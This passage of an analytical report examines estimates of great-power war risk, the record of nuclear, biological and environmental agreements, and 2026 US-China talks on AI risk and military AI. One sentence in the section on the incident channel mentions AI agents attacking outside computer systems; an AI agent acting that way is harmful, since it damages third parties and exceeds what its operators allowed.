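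If a test would need another century of peace to detect a change, its failure to find one so far is weak evidence that nothing has changed. The evidence is even weaker for great-power wars. They make up only about 4% of wars between states, so they could become much less frequent with almost no effect on the overall figures. Nuclear deterrence is a good reason to think they have. The spread of democracy cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought, so it is a poor reason.

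Clare combined the two views. If the risk of a great-power war is constant, it is 2% a year. If peace has become durable, he assumed the risk is a fifth of that, or 0.4%. Before considering how long the peace had lasted, he gave constant risk a 65% chance of being right and durable peace 35%. But 77 years without a great-power war had a 21% chance under constant risk and a 73% chance under durable peace, so accounting for those years changes the probabilities to 35% and 65%. The chance of a war in the following 77 years is 79% on the first view and 27% on the second, for a weighted average of about 45%.

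Clare's starting weights are a matter of judgement, but lowering the starting weight on constant risk from 80% to 40% only reduces the chance of war from 55% to 35%. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a lower estimate of 23.5%.

### Why the largest wars are hard to predict

Most wars are small and a few are enormous. The 95 wars in Clauset's data have a median of 8,000 battle deaths but an average of 334,000, and the Second World War accounts for more than half of all the deaths. Statisticians call this kind of distribution heavy-tailed. Clauset calculates that if Americans' heights followed this pattern with the same average as now, 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

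In the pattern that Clauset fitted, called a power law, the chance that a war kills at least *x* soldiers is proportional to

*x*^−(*α* − 1)

He estimated *α* at 1.53 for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. A war ten times as large is then about 30% as likely, however large the first one was. Long quiet periods are normal under such a law, and a single war can greatly change the average.

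Small changes in *α* greatly change the estimated probability of the largest wars. A war would have to be about 480 times as deadly as the Second World War, counting battle deaths, to kill 8 billion people. If *α* is 1.53, about 4% of wars at least as deadly as the Second World War would reach that size. Clare and a co-author collected published estimates of *α* ranging from 1.35, which implies 12%, to 1.74, which implies 1%.

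The choice of curve matters far more. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo fitted 111 types of curve to yearly war deaths as a share of world population. A power law gave a 0.012% yearly chance of extinction by war, almost the same as Clare had found by a different method. But the median across all the curves was about one in 16 trillion, nearly two billion times smaller. The data include no war anywhere near large enough to cause extinction, so they cannot show which curve is right.

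Clare replied that his own estimate had been too high but that Grilo's was so small that something must have gone wrong. There are good arguments against both estimates. A power law gives a positive probability to a war that kills 80 billion people, ten times as many as exist, so it must stop being accurate for large enough wars. Leaders would also have strong reasons to stop fighting before everyone was dead. But about a third of the wars in the data began before 1900, when armies had no means of killing everyone, so they may be a poor guide to a war with nuclear or biological weapons.

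In his 80,000 Hours profile, published before Grilo's analysis, Clare used two methods to estimate the chance of an extinction-level war. The first was Braumoeller's power law, which gives each war at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing extinction, or about 1.5% over a century with 50 wars. Clare thought this was too high. His second method was to add up the risks from particular weapons. 80,000 Hours puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at about 0.01% over a century, and Clare guessed that half of this risk came from a major conflict. He assumed similar amounts for biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war, which makes 0.025% in all. He settled on a range of 0.025% to 1% for an extinction-level war, and doubled it to allow for wars that do lasting damage without killing everyone.

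The result, 0.05 to 2%, may look compatible with the earlier figures, but the three estimates cover different things:

| Estimate | Period | Size | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Next 100 years | About 1.7 points | All the risk that would disappear if great powers were certain not to fight |
| Clare, 2022 | Until 2100 | 1 to 2% | War, its aftermath and new weapons, including peacetime accidents, but not weaker cooperation |
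| Clare, for 80,000 Hours | Next 100 years | 0.05 to 2% | Lasting damage that a war itself causes |

### Forecasts, and disasters counted twice

Clare's profile also reports forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In March 2023 the forecasts were 20% for a third world war (one with over 10 million deaths) before 2050 and 11% for a global nuclear war by 2070. In June 2023 the forecast for a war between the United States and China before 2035 was 17%. Clare's own 2023 estimates, in *Great power conflict problem profile summary and highlights*, were 30 to 40% for direct conflict between great powers before 2050 and 10% for a third world war.

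These forecasts are more than three years old and are a poor guide to the odds at the end of 2026. They also overlap, because a global nuclear war would probably count as a world war too, so adding the two percentages would count some wars twice. But a nuclear weapon could also explode in a war between smaller states. In 2023 the users put the chance of at least one wartime detonation by 2050 at 31%, higher than the chance they gave a world war.

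Estimates of existential risk have the same problem. If a war drives a government to release an AI system it cannot control, the disaster belongs in estimates of both AI risk and war risk. Ord's tenth is a share of the total risk from all dangers, so it overlaps with his separate figures for AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Clare's profile leaves out cases in which hostility ruins cooperation and someone then deploys dangerous AI by mistake. If most existential risk comes from AI, those cases could matter more than everything the profile counts.

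### What agreements on technology could reduce

Technology is only one cause of war. By one count, 88% of the wars between 1816 and 1980 began between neighbours, often with a border in dispute. China and India fought over their border in 1962, and soldiers died there again in 2020. The most likely cause of a war between the United States and China is Taiwan. An agreement on AI testing would not settle that dispute, which for Beijing is about territory and past injustice and for Washington is partly about its reputation for defending allies.

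Clare uses the economist Chris Blattman's list of the causes of war, which helps show what such agreements can and can't do. Technology cooperation can do little when leaders gain from a war while others suffer, or when they want status or revenge. It can do more when rivals misjudge each other's strength or intentions. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, and both sides sent up fighters, the American ones with nuclear weapons. A quick and credible explanation is valuable at such a moment, though most wars have been started deliberately.

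Blattman's list also includes commitment problems, which arise when one state is gaining power so fast that its rival cannot trust any bargain to last. China's economic growth has already created one. A sudden advance in AI could create a worse one, which verified limits on AI might prevent.

Technology cooperation can also make a war less dangerous without making it less likely. In the example above, with a total risk of 0.87%, lowering the chance of war from 45% to 40% removes only about 0.06 percentage points. Lowering the chance that anyone develops the new weapons from 60% to 45% removes about 0.22 points, even if the dispute over Taiwan does not ease. The inputs are guesses, but with any inputs, making the weapons less likely has the advantage of reducing the risk in both peace and war. If Clare was right in 2022 that future weapons account for nearly all the risk he counted, agreements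 on technology could in principle reduce a large part of it. They would do much less about a conventional war or about who dominates the world after one.

Quarrels over territory also damage cooperation on other subjects. In 2022, China withdrew from climate talks with the United States to protest American conduct over Taiwan. That same year, after invading Ukraine, Russia reportedly obstructed efforts to strengthen the treaty against biological weapons.

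## Whether agreements have changed what rivals build

An agreement on technology makes the future safer only if it changes what governments build. In 1986 the political scientist Ted Greenwood, quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, found that no agreement had held back a technological change that the United States wanted when it signed and could have made while the agreement lasted. He thought one limit might have held back the Soviet Union. SALT II, signed in 1979, capped the warheads on each existing missile, and the largest Soviet missiles could have carried more.

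Greenwood's test is demanding. It covers only new technology, so an agreement could fail it even if governments scrapped thousands of missiles of a known type. It also treats a government's aims as fixed, although a government may lose interest in a missile defence, for example, because its rival has agreed to limit its missiles. It therefore helps to ask also what each side built after signing and what it would probably have built without the agreement.

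### The Baruch Plan and the test bans

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was the most ambitious. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining. It would have its own inspectors, and no country could veto punishing a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic bombs first and agree on controls later.

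Each plan put the early risk on the other side. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own work and admitted inspectors while America still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, America would have disarmed with no way to check whether Soviet scientists were building a bomb, which they were. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and its first reactor started up on 25 December 1946, days before the UN commission voted on Baruch's plan. Neither country changed what it built because of the proposal.

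Later agreements were less ambitious. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen with requirements for checking compliance. The most important nuclear agreements include these:

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each side's own sensors | In force |
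| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five countries | International inspection of civilian nuclear material | In force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites and other remote monitoring | The US left in 2002 |
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other remote monitoring | Expired in 1977 |
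| SALT II (1979) | Launchers, and warheads per missile | Satellites and signals from missile tests | Never in force; the US dropped its limits in 1986 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases and factories | The US left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Inspections until 2020, and exchanges of data | Expired in February 2026 |

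The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961, and within two months it exploded the largest bomb in history. The three countries signed a test ban treaty in 1963, but Maurer (2018) points out in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* that this came only after the Soviets had caught up in atmospheric testing. The treaty did little to hold back weapon designers, because they could still test underground. The United States carried out about two thirds of its more than 1,000 tests after signing it.

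The public gained more, because the superpowers stopped spreading radioactive fallout. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980. They were at an earlier stage of building their arsenals, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the treaty changed where its members tested.

A ban on all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, but the Soviet Union had already stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. The ban has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Its most plausible effect was on China, which had carried out only about 45 tests and had more to learn from further testing. China nevertheless announced a halt in July 1996, two months before signing. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026),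 American officials allege that China has resumed testing, and the two governments have met quietly to discuss it.

### Keeping other countries out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that bitter rivals can cooperate when the limits apply mainly to others. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, American and Soviet diplomats submitted identical drafts of the treaty. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons in return for a vague promise to pursue disarmament. All other members had to forgo nuclear weapons and let international inspectors account for their nuclear material.

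In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries lacked the means or the desire to build weapons, and American allies could rely on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan both pursued weapons in the 1970s until the United States pressed them to stop. Iraq, a party to the treaty, hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War.

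China's history shows how little outsiders can do to stop a large, determined country from building a bomb. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that Khrushchev promised to help China build one, but that the Soviet Union stopped helping in the late 1950s, when the two countries fell out. China tested a bomb anyway in 1964. Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thinks the break helped by forcing Chinese scientists to rely on themselves. The treaty probably mattered most for undecided countries. Inspections made a secret programme riskier for them, and the treaty gave them some assurance that their neighbours were abstaining too.

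### Limits between the superpowers

SALT I froze the number of launchers on each side but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. The United States gave up little it wanted, because it had stopped adding launchers in 1967 and was already fitting its missiles with several independently aimed warheads, a technology in which it led. The Soviet Union was still adding launchers quickly, so it may have given up more, but it soon copied the American technology. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986.

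*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) offers the general explanation that states often use negotiations to advance their own competitive aims. It also notes that historians have few Soviet documents for judging the results. Greenwood could say with some confidence what American officials had wanted, but could not do the same for Soviet officials.

The ABM Treaty seems more likely to have changed what both countries built, because it banned nationwide missile defences. After an amendment in 1974, each could have up to 100 interceptors at a single site. But the United States opened its one site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months, because Congress thought it wasn't worth the money. Since leaving the treaty in 2002, it has installed 44 interceptors of the main type designed to stop long-range missiles. They are in places the treaty ruled out, but their number is below its limit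 of 100. This suggests that cost and technical difficulty limited missile defences more than the treaty did.

The treaty may have had more effect on the missiles that such defences were meant to stop. *Leveraging Strength into Peace*, from New Paradigms Forum, argues that the American withdrawal did only modest damage to arms control. Russia left START II the next day, but that agreement was already moribund. But in 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and called them a response to American missile defences. Governments often blame their rivals for weapons they wanted anyway, but a weapon designed to get round missile defences would be less useful if both sides had kept the ban.

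The INF Treaty has the best claim to have changed what the superpowers deployed. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspectors lived beside a missile factory in each country to watch what came out. Greenwood, writing in 1987, thought the treaty arguably more significant than earlier ones but added that it stopped only one application of a known technology. Both sides could indeed keep similar missiles on ships and aircraft. But that application was dangerous because the American missiles in West Germany could have hit Soviet targets within minutes, leaving leaders almost no time to check a false alarm.

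Two comparisons suggest the two countries would have built more of these missiles without the treaty. China never joined, and in 2017 the American commander in the Pacific testified that about 95% of its land-based missile force would have violated the limits. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile within three weeks of the treaty's end in August 2019. Neither comparison is conclusive, since China had its own reasons for wanting medium-range missiles and the United States had not always wanted them. According to the United States, Russia had broken the treaty before it ended, so even a closely inspected ban weakened once one side wanted the weapon again.

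### After New START

New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein, in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had proposed keeping the main limits for a time, but Kommersant reported in August that Washington had shown no interest and preferred a better agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By late September, no American-Russian nuclear treaty was in force and talks on a replacement had not begun, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

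Warhead limits are difficult to set in a three-way agreement because the arsenals differ so much in size. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each. Equal limits would either let China expand its arsenal or force the others to make enormous cuts. In November, Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they halted their build-up, and that this would be hard for him to do.

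Trump met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association found no steps towards limits on nuclear weapons in their statement. It noted, however, that Xi's remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate. The leaders set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

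The lapse provides a rare chance to see what the two largest nuclear powers build without treaty limits. Both could load spare warheads onto existing missiles much faster than they could build new missiles. If they do, the treaty was probably holding them back. But China's build-up and the war in Ukraine also give them reasons to expand, so the treaty's effect will be hard to isolate.

### A ban that the Soviet Union secretly broke

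President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. His advisers doubted that germs were reliable weapons, and a country with nuclear weapons had little need for biological ones. The United States also had an interest in discouraging weapons of mass destruction that poor countries could afford. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons and came into force in 1975. The convention allows members to work with dangerous germs for peaceful or protective purposes.

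The convention did not provide for inspectors. A member that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. This arrangement seemed tolerable to a government that had already given up its weapons and thought them of little use.

At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to do the opposite and use genetic engineering to create strains better suited to war than the natural pathogens it had studied as weapons since the 1920s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1972. One programme developed weapons against people and another against crops and livestock. Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug enterprise, provided much of the cover.

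In *Biohazard*, his memoir of helping to run Biopreparat, Alibek writes that the Soviet Union built the largest and most advanced biological warfare establishment in the world in the twenty years after it endorsed the Biological Weapons Convention. He describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories.

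Nobody outside Russia can be sure why the Soviet Union pursued biological weapons, because the documents are still secret. Zilinskas relies on scientists who defected or later talked, and even senior Biopreparat staff did not know how the Politburo reached its decisions. He thinks one cause was the poor state of Soviet biology. Scientists who wanted money for modern genetics found they could get it by promising weapons.

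Another possible cause was an American deception. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the United States ran a disinformation campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a secret programme of its own. This may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Without inspections, the United States could not catch the Soviet Union breaking the agreement or convincingly prove its own compliance.

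In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years. The West learned the full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only from senior scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992. After the first defection, the United States and Britain confronted Moscow in May 1990. Alibek delivered Biopreparat's written denial to the deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov, who told him he knew none of it was true. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to stop, but Zilinskas reports that senior Russian officials under Putin have gone back to denying it.

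The Biological Weapons Convention probably had little direct effect on the two countries that mattered most. The United States had ended its weapons program before it signed, and the Soviet Union expanded its own anyway. The treaty might have done some harm, because a secret arsenal is more useful when the rival has disarmed, and a signed promise can make intelligence agencies less suspicious. But the Soviet decision came so close to the signing that nobody can show that one influenced the other.

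The case for the convention therefore depends on its effect elsewhere. It now has 189 parties (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*), and no government openly defends having biological weapons. The Soviet Union had to hide its programme, which made it harder to train troops and gave defectors something to reveal. This is real but weak evidence of the convention's effect, because most armies find germs unattractive anyway, since germs act slowly and can infect the side that uses them.

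Inspections for biological weapons would have been much harder to design than those for missiles. The same tank can grow a vaccine or anthrax, and a laboratory can destroy its cultures before inspectors arrive. Negotiators spent six years on an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. American, British and Russian experts visited some of each other's sites in the 1990s, but Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to them. *Russia Biological Overview*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, says considerable uncertainty remains about whether Russia dismantled the weapons programme it inherited from the Soviet Union.

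Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still discussing verification. In September 2026, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* reported that a working group had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a conference in 2027. Verification is one of seven subjects the group has to cover.

### Ozone and smallpox

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows how much rivals can achieve when nobody gains much by cheating. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and foams. Governments first planned to halve production, but soon moved to end it. Production of ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 99%. Some decline would have happened anyway, since the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but world use was rising again by the mid-1980s. In a later simulation by NASA scientists in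 which use kept rising, about two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

Limiting CFCs was easier than arms control because the United States, the biggest producer, wanted to act whatever other countries did. American officials estimated that avoiding skin cancers would be worth far more than the cost of replacing CFCs, even if the United States acted alone, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a trust dilemma. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes. The choice was less obvious for poorer countries, so the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, and richer members later set up a fund to pay for the switch.

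Compliance was also easy to check because CFCs mix into the air, where they can be measured, whereas a secret anthrax laboratory gives inspectors no comparable signal. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again soon afterwards.

Smallpox eradication began with a Soviet proposal to the World Health Organization in 1958. The disease was still killing perhaps two million people a year in 1967, when an American, Donald Henderson, took charge of an intensified campaign. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Rich countries had already eliminated the disease at home, so others might eventually have done the same without the Soviet vaccine, but eradication would probably have taken longer, with many more deaths.

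The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate against smallpox because neither became weaker when the other supplied vaccine to India, and neither could gain an advantage by secretly doing less. It also helped that the virus had no animal host and caused a rash that made cases easy to find. But the cooperation did not extend to weapons. During the campaign, Soviet scientists brought home a virulent strain from India, and the Soviet military turned it into a weapon. Success against a shared danger is therefore poor evidence that the same governments will keep a promise about arms.

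### Sharing safety without limiting arms

Rivals can also make weapons safer without giving any up. The United States, for example, told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the coded locks it had introduced in the early 1960s. Sharing the idea carried little risk for the Americans, because a lock makes a bomb harder to steal or misuse without making it more destructive. The effect of sharing it is uncertain, since Soviet leaders already kept tight control over their warheads and had strong reasons to develop locks themselves.

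Sharing is harder when the recipient might also learn something else. In the 1990s Chinese scientists reportedly asked for similar help with warhead locks, and the Clinton administration refused. Hecker, who is well informed but not neutral because he once headed one of the American laboratories that had contact with China, thinks Americans exaggerate what China gained from that contact. He believes cooperation helped China develop a modern nuclear regulator and protect its nuclear materials better, and that people who credit its weapons programme mainly to theft underestimate Chinese scientists.

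The Americans sometimes learned from the contacts too. Harold Agnew, who had directed Los Alamos in the 1970s, was the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He told his hosts that he was interested in geology, and they let him take home pieces of rock from the drilling. Los Alamos wanted to analyse them because the type of rock affects the seismic signal from an underground explosion, so knowing it helps outsiders estimate the explosion's size.

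Agreements on military conduct had clearer results. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, such as not simulating attacks on each other. By one count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 soon after the agreement. Improving relations in those years may explain part of the drop, but the rules were specific and captains could follow them at once.

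Broader scientific cooperation was less reliable. Another agreement of 1972 set up 11 joint US-Soviet research groups. Carey reports in *Science, Technology and Superpowers* that a few did respectable work, several struggled, and all depended on political relations. The United States and China also opened a joint nuclear security training centre near Beijing ten years ago, but rivalry has since derailed official contacts, according to NTI (2026). Experts still met there unofficially in July.

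CISSM's *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) recounts how American officials came to think after the Cold War that paying for practical projects could reduce nuclear dangers faster than treaties. By 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia, and the United States had helped pay for the work. In Kazakhstan, American-funded teams later dismantled a factory built to make anthrax by the ton, something the Biological Weapons Convention had failed to achieve. But these governments were short of money and wanted good relations with Washington, and neither is true of China today.

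### What such a small record can show

There are over a dozen verified nuclear agreements, few enough that chance alone could mislead us. If each agreement had a 22% chance of changing what a country built, 12 independent agreements would still all fail about one time in twenty. The real agreements are weaker evidence than that because they are not independent, since the same two governments signed most of them.

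The choice of cases also creates a bias. Governments are most willing to sign when they are giving up something they don't much want, so high compliance may only show that they had little interest in what they gave up. Where the stakes are highest, as with the Baruch Plan, there may be no agreement to study. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, avoid part of this problem by including every technology that states have turned into distinct weapons since the industrial revolution, whether or not anyone agreed to control it.

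"Dual Use Deception", a 2023 paper by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, finds that two features of a technology affect whether rivals can agree to limit it. The harder it is for outsiders to tell military from civilian uses, the more closely inspectors have to look. The more the technology is used across the rest of the economy and the armed forces, the more unrelated secrets an inspection would expose. Medium-range missiles were easier to inspect because they had no civilian use and inspectors could count them at a few known sites. Biology is harder because its military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and inspections would expose many unrelated secrets.

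*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives a similar list of conditions that make arms control more likely to succeed: the line between permitted and forbidden weapons is clear, few countries can build the weapons, the weapons don't offer a decisive advantage, and each side can check compliance. Negotiations have failed before because the line was vague. *Arms Control and Arms Race* describes a Geneva conference between the world wars where Britain, France and the United States called aircraft carriers defensive, while Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union called them offensive.

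The condition about decisive advantage is the most discouraging, because it makes restraint least likely for the weapons that most need it. *AI and Arms Control* contrasts the ban on permanently blinding lasers, which has held well so far, with failed attempts to limit submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities. An army can do without blinding lasers, but in both world wars governments came to think that submarines or bombers might bring victory.

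A treaty can also look more effective than it is when the same event leads to both the treaty and the arms cuts. The world has about a fifth as many nuclear warheads as it had in 1986, and verified treaties required some of the cuts. But in late 1991 Bush and Gorbachev announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or any inspection. The end of the Cold War made both the treaties and these withdrawals possible, so the treaties explain only part of the reduction.

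The Montreal Protocol and smallpox eradication changed the most, and in both cases each country gained by taking part and had little to gain by cheating. Among weapons agreements, the INF Treaty has the best evidence of a large effect between rivals, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. Rules for avoiding accidents and projects to secure dangerous materials have a good record at low cost, although their benefits are smaller or harder to measure. Unverified bans on work that is easy to hide have the worst record, at least when a government wants to cheat.

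A narrower version of Greenwood's finding still holds. Agreements have removed known weapons, moved tests underground and kept some countries from starting weapons programs. None of these cases shows an agreement stopping a great power from inventing a weapon that its leaders believed would be decisive, which is what a treaty against superintelligence might have to do.

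## What the United States and China can agree on

The AI agreements between the United States and China so far require very little of either country. Both governments have promised to discuss AI's risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, and both say that people must stay in control, but neither has accepted a limit on what it may build.

### From Geneva to Washington

Officials from the two countries held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese government called the exchange professional and constructive, and used it to argue that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the meeting stalled. They want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts.

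The two sides may also have wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated them mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated them as a way to manage security risks. This difference matters most when relations worsen. A government that sees talks as a sign of goodwill has a reason to suspend them then, as China did with climate talks in 2022, even though that is when a channel for managing risk would be most useful.

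In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It was easy to make, since neither country was known to be planning to give that decision to a machine, and it included no way to verify compliance.

Official talks resumed during Trump's second term. In May 2026 he visited Beijing, and China's foreign ministry then announced that the two leaders had agreed to a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Experts from both countries were already discussing AI's dangers at universities and think tanks (Ruwitch, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, 2026). In the days before Xi's return visit to Washington, economic officials discussed the idea of an AI communication channel (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue'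 with China*, 2026).

The Washington summit, from 23 to 25 September, produced the first standing arrangements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two governments' nearly identical texts. Both governments announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange will happen "by November 2026" according to the American text and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese one.

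The two texts also differ in what they call the technology. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, throughout, which is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". The American term is therefore not evidence that the governments have begun to negotiate over superintelligence in the usual sense.

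Berkowitz also pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. It is unclear, for example, whether the new arrangement would have obliged Washington to tell Beijing when OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems this year. If a Chinese company's agents did the same to an American bank, a quick explanation from Beijing might stop the United States from treating the intrusion as an attack by the Chinese state. But the explanation would also be an admission, and a government might prefer to say nothing if it thought the other side would not trace the intrusion.

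Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), China's own list of results, adds that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An AI incident that looked like an attack would probably involve the armed forces quickly, so this memorandum may matter as much as the AI channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. It also quoted Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

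### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions, because the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

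Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him describing it in at least two ways. The broader version is that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and the narrower is that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

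The narrow and broad versions would have very different effects. Suppose a general orders an attack and then lets a thousand drones choose their own targets. That satisfies the narrow version, because a person launched the operation, but breaks the broad one. The narrow version would rule out a war that a machine starts alone, but would allow most of the automation that armies want.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and wanted AI always to remain under human control, but it quotes no joint commitment on military decisions. This is consistent with Bessent's description but doesn't confirm it. The 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons is stronger evidence of a real agreement than one official's television interview, because both governments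 published it.

According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained by 28 November how the military understanding would work. Compliance would be very hard to verify in any case. An inspector could count drones, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. The pledge therefore depends on each military wanting to control its own weapons. Commanders usually want this, but they may want it less in a fast battle where waiting for human approval means losing.

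Trump and Xi should meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it largely as a setting for the two leaders. AsiaOne listed a set of tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce as unfinished business for Miami. Xinhua reported that the two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which could include AI.

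### Chips, copying and the wish to lead

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, with a licence, but nothing better. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

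The controls both help and hinder cooperation. The United States could offer to relax them in exchange for limits that China would not otherwise accept. But they also push China towards chips that outsiders can't count. Nvidia knows how many chips it sells, and Washington could require it to build monitoring features into them. Washington doesn't know how many chips a factory in China makes. Asia Times (2026) reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs would only speed up the country's self-sufficiency. If they are right, the controls slow China now but make a later agreement harder to verify.

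The two governments also disagree about copying. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The dispute makes American companies less willing to show Chinese experts how their models work, even when the subject is safety.

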